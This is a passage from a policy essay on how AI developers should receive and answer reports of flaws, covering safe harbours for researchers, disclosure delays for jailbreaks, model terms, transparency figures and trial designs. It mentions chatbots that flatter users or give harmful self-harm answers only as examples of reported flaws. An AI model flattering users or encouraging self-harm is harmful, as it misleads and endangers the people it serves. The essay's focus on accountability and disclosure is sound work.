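A company's safe harbour restricts only the company's own actions. HackerOne, which sells disclosure services, has therefore also asked for changes in the law. *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, by Cohen and Sherrets, reports that the company supported an exemption from copyright restrictions for good-faith AI research and urged the US Department of Justice to extend its protections for security research to AI research. In the meantime, a developer can copy the sentence in CISA's template that commits an agency to making its authorisation known if somebody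 else takes legal action over permitted research.

Companies that sign the EU code already accept a limited safe harbour. They agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing private data. They may delay publication of a finding for no more than 30 business days after learning of it, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase a systemic risk. But the safe harbour appears in a measure about evaluators the company gives access to, so it may not protect someone who finds a flaw uninvited. The bounty policies that OpenAI and Anthropic publish don't limit how long the company can delay publication, though either company may have separate terms for evaluators it gives access to.

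Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep non-disclosure agreements but narrow them. Researchers would keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret, but could describe their work in general terms once the flaw was fixed or a reasonable time had passed. They could also warn governments and other developers whose models have the same flaw. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, is more hostile to these agreements. The essay quotes her asking why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

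How long a researcher should wait before publishing depends on the finding. Transluce classes a flaw as a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could use it to cause concrete harm soon, and a specific repair is feasible. Its definition includes universal jailbreaks. For behavioural flaws, the right wait depends partly on whether publicity would help people choose safer products without being much use to attackers. Telling the public that a chatbot flatters its users, for example, may protect some of them immediately.

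A dangerous jailbreak that nobody knows how to repair fails the third condition of Transluce's definition, but publishing the method could do more damage than publishing one that a company can block next week. A separate exception lets Transluce withhold dangerous details of any flaw. A developer's promise should likewise base the waiting period on whether publication would help someone cause harm, not on whether the company calls the problem a security vulnerability.

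Transluce may also withhold some of its examples to test later whether a repair works on cases the developer has not seen. Developers should allow this, because they might otherwise block only the reported prompts and leave the underlying flaw in place.

### Appeals and an independent clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want independent experts to hear appeals and apply the company's published criteria. The company could overrule the experts only with its leaders' approval, and would have to include each time it did so in published statistics. Its leaders would then have to take responsibility if the company repeatedly graded findings too low.

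Hiring an outside expert for every complaint about an invented fact would cost too much. An employee who took no part in the original decision could hear those appeals instead. Outside experts make more sense for severe findings and for disputes about how long a researcher must keep a method secret. Experts whom the developer chooses and pays are not fully independent, so the developer should at least publish their names and how it selects them.

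For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house. A researcher would send it one report. Its staff would grade the finding by criteria developed with the AI companies and ask specialists to check any dangerous output. They would then warn every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited period for repairs before the researcher could publish. Participating companies would fund the rewards. The clearing house would also publish how many jailbreaks it received, how severe they were, and how long each company took to fix them.

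The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software since 1988. Longpre and Appel propose a centre with a wider remit, which would pass reports about all kinds of AI flaws to developers, app makers, hosting services and others who might need to act.

A clearing house would make it harder for one company to hide a finding that affects several. But its collection of working jailbreaks would be valuable to thieves, and companies that disliked its grades could threaten to stop paying. It would also need staff who could judge very different harms, from weapons advice to flattery. The idea is promising, but nobody has yet shown that it would bring in more or better reports about AI.

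A single developer can provide some of the same benefits now. It can let researchers warn other companies, and tell those researchers whether it has passed on the finding itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have already agreed to share such information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to know how much the companies use this agreement.

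### Objections from developers

The promise below sets no deadline for repairs, so Google's objection that jailbreaks take long-term work to fix does not apply to it. It does set a deadline of 20 business days for a decision, which should usually be enough for staff to establish whether a failure occurs.

Limited resources are a harder objection. When CISA issued its directive, Moussouris said in Duo's *CISA Issues Final Order on Federal Vulnerability Disclosure But Questions Remain* that agencies had limited people and technology, and that handling reports could take them away from more important security work. She also rejected the idea that an agency could build its process while still writing its policy. An AI developer should likewise test its deadlines privately before publishing them. If staff take 35 days over most decisions, the company should hire more people or promise 40 days,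 rather than publish a 20-day target that it would usually miss.

Some people will abuse any promise, perhaps by appealing every decision or splitting one finding into ten reports. The model terms allow one appeal per decision and require the reporter to identify a mistake or supply new evidence. Group replies and limits on open reports can contain much of the remaining abuse.

Lawyers may worry that a court will treat a reply as an admission. Companies that sign the EU code recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and a developer could put a similar sentence in its receipts. That sentence might not protect the developer in court, but it would let staff reply without first settling who was to blame.

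### Terms for ordinary users

The wording and deadlines in the next three sets of terms are a model, which a developer should adapt to its staff and local law. Ordinary users need the shortest terms, since most will read them only after something has gone wrong:

> If you write to tell us that our AI went wrong, we will immediately send you a copy of your report and a reference number. The thumbs-down button only sends us a rating, which we count but do not answer. If you report that someone has been harmed, a person will read your report and write back within 3 business days. Software may help us answer other reports, and we will tell you if it did. Within 20 business days, we will tell you whether we agree that there is a problem, and why. You can use your reference number to check progress, and we will email you when anything changes. We cannot promise to fix every problem, but we will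 tell you within 10 business days of changing something or deciding not to. If you think we made a mistake, you can tell us what we missed and ask once for a different person to look again. They will answer within 20 business days. You may publish your conversation and our replies. We ask you to leave out other people's private information and anything that would help someone cause serious harm. We will not close your account or take legal action because you reported a problem in good faith.

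Nearly all the exact deadlines are judgements, because no trial has compared different deadlines. The table gives the basis for each kind of promise.

| Promise | Deadline | Basis | If the company misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Immediately | Law, for illegal content only; otherwise judgement | Staff check daily for reports without a receipt and send one |
| Reply from a person | 3 business days, if someone was harmed | Judgement, partly modelled on Article 12 | The duty manager replies the same day |
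| Decision with reasons | 20 business days | Law, for notice of decisions on illegal content; interviews, for reasons | The user gets an explanation and a new date, and may appeal at once |
| Updates | When the status changes | Surveys of researchers; judgement for users | The progress page shows the report as overdue |
| Outcome | 10 business days after a change or a decision not to make one | Kampala trial, which tested action and messages together | A manager sends the notice and explains the delay |
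| Freedom to publish | No wait | Judgement | The company withdraws any demand for silence |
| No retaliation | From the first report | Judgement, adapted from safe harbours for researchers | The company restores the account and drops any legal action |
| Appeal | 20 business days | Law, for information on redress over illegal content; otherwise judgement | A manager from another team takes over |

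A company with hundreds of millions of users might find even these terms expensive. It should try grouping reports to reduce the work before it considers removing the right to a reasoned decision.

### Terms for researchers

Researchers need more detail because they may invest weeks in a finding and face legal risk while they test it. The terms should apply to anyone who follows the rules, including people who do not think of themselves as researchers:

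> You may test our public products under these terms without applying or signing a non-disclosure agreement. Use your own accounts and test data, do not disrupt the service, and stop when you have shown the problem. If you come across someone else's private data, stop, tell us, and do not share it. Do not use a finding to threaten anyone. If you follow these rules in good faith, we will not sue you, report you to the police or suspend your account for testing or publishing. If somebody else takes legal action against you, we will confirm that we authorised the testing. These terms override anything conflicting in our terms of use. We will confirm receipt of your report within 1 business day, and a named person will contact you within 5. Within 20 business days, we will tell you whether we accept the finding, how severe we think it is, which published criteria we applied, and how often the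 failure occurred in our tests. Until we close the report, we will update you at least every 30 days, even if nothing has changed. We will tell you the outcome within 5 business days of making a change or deciding not to. You may publish at any time if the details would not help someone cause harm. Otherwise, please wait until we have fixed the problem or until 30 business days after your report, whichever comes first. If publishing the method would still be seriously dangerous, we may ask you to keep it private for longer. An independent expert will decide whether that is justified and review the decision every three months. Even then, you may say that you reported a serious problem and describe how we treated you, as long as you do not reveal which safeguard it affects. You may privately warn a government body or another affected developer at any time. You may also keep back some examples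 to test our fix. You may appeal our decision once, and you will get an answer within 20 business days. An independent expert will hear appeals about severe findings.

The 30-business-day limit is about six weeks, which falls within the 30 to 60 days that Anthropic and Transluce generally allow when they find security vulnerabilities in other organisations' products. A developer could defend any period in this range, but not an open-ended wait for permission.

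| Promise | Deadline | Basis | If the company misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | 1 business day | Standard: CISA's template allows 3 | A duty reviewer confirms receipt personally |
| Reply from a named person | 5 business days | Judgement | The head of the review team takes over the case |
| Decision with reasons | 20 business days | Survey: slow replies and poor verdicts were hunters' main difficulties | The researcher may appeal immediately |
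| Updates | At least every 30 days | Survey: two-thirds of researchers expected regular updates | The head of the review team writes within 2 business days |
| Outcome | 5 business days after a change or a decision not to make one | Survey: 95% expected to hear when the company resolved the problem | The researcher may ask the independent expert to obtain an answer |
| Right to publish | No more than 30 business days, unless the method is seriously dangerous | EU code, for a narrower group | The researcher may publish; the expert rules on dangerous methods |
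| Safe harbour | From the start of testing | CISA's template; researchers' proposals | The company drops the action, restores access and pays the researcher's legal costs |
| Appeal | 20 business days | Judgement; Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal | A senior executive explains the delay in writing |

Even if the company misses its deadline, the researcher should never be free to publish a method for making a chemical weapon. In such cases the penalty has to be something else, such as letting the researcher tell the regulator and the public that the company failed to respond.

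These terms apply to products that anyone can use. A developer might reasonably require a non-disclosure agreement before it lets someone test an unreleased model or one without its normal safeguards. The agreement should still include the exceptions that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, and the developer's safe harbour should cover the testing. But no company can authorise a researcher to break criminal law, so the testing rules should name any material that people must not create or keep, such as child sexual abuse images.

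### Terms for urgent danger

An urgent report might concern a user whom a chatbot is encouraging to hurt themselves, or someone using the system to stalk another person. The reporter may have no account and no idea which model was involved:

> If someone may be in immediate danger, call your local emergency number first. We cannot send help. Then choose "someone is in danger" on our form, where you can leave any question blank. A person will read your message within 1 hour, day or night, and reply within 4 hours. We will tell you our first decision, with reasons, within 24 hours. We will then update you every day until we have dealt with the danger or handed the case to the authorities, and tell you the outcome within 1 business day. If privacy law stops us from telling you what we did about another person's account, we will say so and explain how the police can request its records. You can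 ask the senior person on duty to review our decision, and they will answer within 24 hours. You may warn the police, a regulator or anyone at risk without asking us. We will not punish you if you raise the alarm in good faith and turn out to be wrong.

The deadlines here are based on judgement. The EU code gives companies two days to report the most serious incidents to the AI Office, but someone who fears a murder or suicide cannot wait that long for a reply. The terms include daily updates because a developer can reply quickly and then go silent, as Jane Doe alleges happened to her.

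| Promise | Deadline | If the company misses it |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads the report | 1 hour | Software alerts a second employee, then a senior manager |
| Reply from a person | 4 hours | The senior manager contacts the reporter directly |
| First decision with reasons | 24 hours | An executive takes over and considers temporary restrictions |
| Updates and outcome | Daily, then 1 business day after the case closes | The senior manager writes the same day |
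| Review of the decision | 24 hours | The executive on call decides |
| Freedom to warn others; protection for honest mistakes | Immediately | The company withdraws any threat and restores access |

Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs even before counting holidays and sick leave. A large developer can afford that, but a small one may have to promise a reply the next morning. It should state its hours at the top of the form so that nobody waits through the night for an answer.

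### What to leave out

A developer should not promise a fix for every report, since it will reject some and will not know how to fix others. It should not give a repair date until its engineers know the cause, and if it misses that date, it should explain why in its next update.

A developer should not promise to keep a report completely confidential or to delete it on request. A court may demand the report, and companies that sign the EU code agree to keep their records of serious incidents for at least five years. The developer can instead list who may see the report and promise not to publish the reporter's name without permission.

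When a developer uses phrases such as "promptly", "where appropriate" and "we take every report seriously", the reporter can't check whether it has kept its word. OpenAI's promise of updates when there is something "noteworthy" has the same weakness. "We will write every 30 days, even if nothing has changed" is much more useful because the reporter can tell whether the developer has done it.

Finally, the developer should date each version of its terms and keep the old ones online. If it later lengthens a deadline or narrows the safe harbour, the change should apply only to tests started and reports sent afterwards. Otherwise, someone could begin testing with permission and lose it before sending their findings.

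## Testing whether the promises work

A developer can test its replies by randomly sending first-time reporters one of two versions and counting how many report again. About 610 people would be enough to detect a rise from 22% to 32% in the share who do. No AI developer appears to have published such a trial. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish some figures about reports, but too few to tell whether better replies would improve the reports they receive.

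### Six figures to publish

A developer could publish six statistics every quarter so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its promises. The developer can improve any of these statistics without treating reporters better, so each needs a safeguard.

| Figure | How a company could game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct valid reports | Count one flaw several times, or accept trivial reports | Publish the rules for merging reports, and a breakdown by severity |
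| Valid share | Make the form so demanding that casual users give up | Publish how many people started the form but did not finish it |
| Median and slowest-tenth time to a human reply | Count automatic messages or one-line notes | Count only replies in which a person deals with the report |
| Share closed with reasons | Paste the same stock reason into every notice | Let an outsider read a random sample of reports and notices |
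| Return rate | Count reminders and complaints as new reports | Count only reports about a different failure |
| Serious flaws first seen in public | Silence researchers with NDAs, or avoid looking | Publish the search method and the number of findings under NDAs |

Response time is probably the easiest to game. On HackerOne's bounty platform, a first response can be a comment or a change in the report's status. According to HackerOne's *Response Target Metrics*, most automated actions don't count, but messages that a company's own software sends with an API token (a kind of password for programs) do. Closing a report as spam stops the clock for resolving it, just as a repair would, and reopening it doesn't restart the clock. Staff could therefore close a difficult report on time, reopen it the next day and still meet their target. HackerOne says companies can also choose which average times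 to show on their public page.

Response time should be measured from when the reporter submits the report. *There is literally zero funding* (2026) describes a workshop where trusted flaggers, organisations whose reports of illegal content get priority under EU law, debated whether to time a platform from submission or from its confirmation of receipt. If a platform takes five days to confirm receipt, timing it from confirmation makes it look five days faster.

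A median alone is not enough. HackerOne prefers medians to averages because one-off cases don't skew them, according to its *Response Target Benchmarks*, but a company could ignore one report in ten forever and its median would hardly change. In an earlier round of EU monitoring, described in the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*, companies assessed 64.4% of reports in less than 24 hours, so the median was under a day, yet 22.9% took more than two days. The slowest-tenth time, within which companies assessed 90% of reports, would have been between two days and a week.

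Measures of response time should include reports still awaiting a decision. Soon after OpenAI's first bounty opened, Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI was accepting or rejecting findings within two hours on average. That average could include only reports that already had a decision, so in the programme's first days it would have left out those that took longer to decide.

The valid share also needs the number of reports beside it, since curl's recovered in 2026 while its workload grew.

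### What AI developers publish now

EU law requires OpenAI to publish data on reports of illegal or rule-breaking content from users in the EU, including the median number of hours it took to act. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the figure for each broad category is the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many reports each subcategory contains. If 1,000 reports in one subcategory took 100 hours each, five in another took two hours each, and five in a third took one hour each, the category's published median would be two hours, even though 99% of the reports took 100 hours. The time until OpenAI acts may also differ from the time until the reporter hears about it.

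OpenAI and Anthropic prominently publish figures on the reports they send to others. The headline numbers on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page include 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the vulnerabilities its models find in open-source software. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers, who had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629. Anthropic's published bounty policy, which covers reports it receives, contains no such figures. Anthropic could publish counts of those reports in much the same categories.

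The dashboard's figures also depend on what is counted. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed as real, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says this includes duplicates and bugs the maintainers do not intend to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without that outside check, so the 94.2% is weak evidence about most of what maintainers received. The number of reports also fell between October and November because Anthropic found that many were duplicates and stopped counting them.

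Google mainly publishes figures on rewards. In 2025 it paid more than $17 million to over 700 researchers, and one invitation-only event on AI produced more than 70 reports, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. The post omits response times and the share of reports that were valid. Soon after the safety bounty opened, Quinn reported Bugcrowd's count of 417 rewarded security findings for OpenAI. That count also leaves out everyone whose report earned nothing.

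Even figures required by law can be unreliable. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared two official sources on how eight social networks responded to reports of illegal content in the second half of 2025. Snapchat's entries in the EU's database showed 1,755,538 actions taken in response to such reports, while its own transparency report showed 2,961. LinkedIn's figures were 24,570 and 484. The two sources should describe the same activity, so an outsider who used only one of them could reach the wrong conclusion.

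The EU has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the stricter rules for such services, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The rules include a yearly independent audit. The accounting firm KPMG examined the 2024/25 audit reports on other large services and found that auditors most often gave negative opinions on the duty to send timely decision notices that explain how to appeal, doing so in 43% of reports.

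### A trial of two replies

Published figures can show that a company replies quickly, but not that quick or informative replies cause people to report again. A randomised trial can test the effect of a reply's content by sending some people a standard reply and others a more informative one. Both replies should keep the company's existing promises, so that nobody goes unanswered. The standard reply might give the decision and a one-sentence reason. The informative reply would add what the report lacked, whether staff already knew about the failure, and how to avoid the failure in the meantime.

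Before the trial starts, the company should publish its plan and name one main outcome, such as whether the person reports a different failure within six months. It can also list measures of quality, such as the number of distinct valid reports per person, how complete they are and how severe the failures are. If the company chose the main outcome after seeing the results, it could pick whichever looked best. With five independent outcomes, each tested at the 5% level, there is a 23% chance that at least one will seem to show an effect even if the replies made no difference.

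Staff then exclude urgent reports, which a person answers outside the trial, and reports from people who have reported before or gave no contact details. For everyone else, staff write the decision and the notes for a fuller reply before software shows which version the person will get. This stops staff from judging one group's reports more generously. Both versions should go out after the same delay, or the trial would test speed as well as content. Anyone who reports again during the six months should get the same version as before.

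People who work together or use the same forum may show each other their replies, so when the company knows of such a group, it should assign everyone in it to the same version. It should also check that the messages arrive.

Graders who don't know which reply each person received should judge the new reports. Software can remove earlier correspondence, along with giveaways such as "I've included the date, as you suggested". Two graders should independently judge some of the same reports to check how often they agree.

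At the end of the test, the company should compare everyone it assigned to each version, including people who never opened the message, because comparing only the reports that arrive can be misleading. Suppose each group has 300 people. In the standard group, 66 return and send 80 reports, of which 56 are valid. In the informative group, 96 return and send 130 reports, of which 78 are valid. The valid share is lower in the informative group (60% rather than 70%), but the company gets 22 more valid reports from the same number of people.

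### How many reporters the trial needs

The 22% starting point is the return rate among Swedish doctors who received the usual feedback. Suppose the company wants to detect a rise to 32%. It chooses a 5% significance level and 80% power, which means that the trial would detect a true rise of that size four times out of five. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)²

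Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two return rates, and the *z* values from the normal distribution are 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 for 80% power.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add the *z* values and square the sum | (1.96 + 0.84)² | 7.84 |
| Variation in the standard group | 0.22 × 0.78 | 0.1716 |
| Variation in the informative group | 0.32 × 0.68 | 0.2176 |
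| Add the two variations | 0.1716 + 0.2176 | 0.3892 |
| Square the difference in return rates | (0.32 − 0.22)² | 0.01 |
| People per group | 7.84 × 0.3892 / 0.01 | About 305 |

A company with 100 suitable first-time reporters a week could therefore recruit both groups in just over six weeks.

The test needs more people if they come from shared workplaces or forums, where people tend to behave alike. The required number grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average group size and ρ measures how alike the members of a group are. With five people per group and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1.2, which raises the requirement to 366 people for each version.

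Detecting a smaller effect, such as a rise from 22% to 27%, would require far more people, about 1,160 per group. Ordinary AI users may also return less often than doctors. If only 5% normally returned, detecting a rise to 7% would take about 2,200 people per group. A large developer could enroll that many, but a small one might need to recruit for a year or run the trial jointly with others.

A company should not treat an unclear result as proof that informative replies are useless. If 25% of reporters returned after informative replies and 22% returned after other replies, with 305 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 4 points worse to 10 points better. The company should publish that interval.

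### Introducing the replies in stages

Some companies will not give two people different replies to similar reports. They can instead introduce the new replies to one language or product at a time, in random order, and compare those that have switched with those still waiting. Unlike with the trial of two replies, a company that currently answers nobody can also learn how replying compares with silence, and whether word of better replies attracts people who have never reported.

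A before-and-after comparison could easily mislead a company about whether its new replies increase reporting. Suppose the company switches German-language reports to the new replies in March, and reports rise from 200 in February to 300. It also releases a new model in March, and French-language reports, which still get the old replies, rise from 200 to 280. If the release affects both languages equally, the new replies explain only about 20 of the 100 extra German reports. If a German newspaper also runs a story that month about chatbots giving bad medical advice, the story might account for those 20.

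Two languages are too few to rule that out. With eight languages switching in random order, one a month, a single news story is unlikely to produce a rise after every switch. The company should fix the dates in advance, avoid planned model releases, and record news coverage and unexpected changes to its products. It should also track the model's failure rate in a random sample of conversations. With monthly stages, the comparison captures only people who return quickly, so a company interested in six-month return rates would need longer gaps.

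### Test reports from outside

Outsiders can send reports to a company and see how it replies, though they cannot choose which replies it sends. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tried this with OpenAI's reporting form for EU users in September 2025. Its researchers used an account in the name of a fictional 13-year-old girl to report 20 harmful ChatGPT answers about self-harm, suicide and eating disorders. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, they received one reply in two weeks. The reply arrived after seven days and did not identify which report it was answering.

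The result is worrying but is a poor estimate of how often OpenAI replies. Even if the 20 reports had been independent, one reply would be compatible with a true reply rate anywhere from 0.1% to 25%. All 20 came from one account and two conversations, so staff may have treated them as a single case. CCDH also tested only one form and counted only replies that arrived within two weeks.

A better audit would send reports through every channel, from several accounts and on different days. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024) shows why comparing channels matters. Researchers posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X, then reported half as copyright infringement and half as non-consensual nudity. X removed all the images in the copyright group within 25 hours and none of the others in more than three weeks. A new test might turn out differently, because since May 2026 US law has required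 platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid report (Hindi, 2026).

Auditors need to get their own reports right. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) describes a test in which outside monitors reported alleged hate speech to social networks. CADE's *First results published under revised EU code on illegal hate speech* reports that the platforms reviewed most of the reports within 24 hours and gave the monitors feedback. But a significant share of the cases were disputed or erroneous, partly because monitors had misused the reporting channels, according to Digital Watch's *EU monitoring highlights platform performance under revised hate speech code*. An auditor of AI companies should therefore have two independent experts confirm each flaw, and check that it falls within the channel's published scope. The auditor should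 then record separately when the automatic receipt, the first human reply and the reasoned decision arrive.

About 30 reports per channel would be enough to reveal serious neglect. If the reports were independent and none got a human reply, the true reply rate would probably be below 10%. Thirty reports would be too few to distinguish a company that answers 80% of reports from one that answers 90%.

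Test reports also take time that staff could spend on real ones, so auditors should send no more than they need, and none to a channel run by a few volunteers. Auditors should report real flaws that they have reproduced safely, and keep dangerous material out of ordinary support forms. They should never invent an emergency. A reviewer who believed that CCDH's fictional girl was in danger might have left a real case to look for her. To test the urgent channel, an auditor could agree on a drill with a senior manager, who keeps the date secret from the reviewers and can stop the drill if a real emergency arrives.

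An ethics board should approve the plan, and the auditor should tell the company afterwards which reports were tests, so that the company can remove them from its figures. Auditors can avoid most of these problems by asking people who send real reports to forward the replies they receive. But people who feel badly treated are more likely to volunteer, so the auditor should recruit people when they send their reports, before they know how the company will respond.
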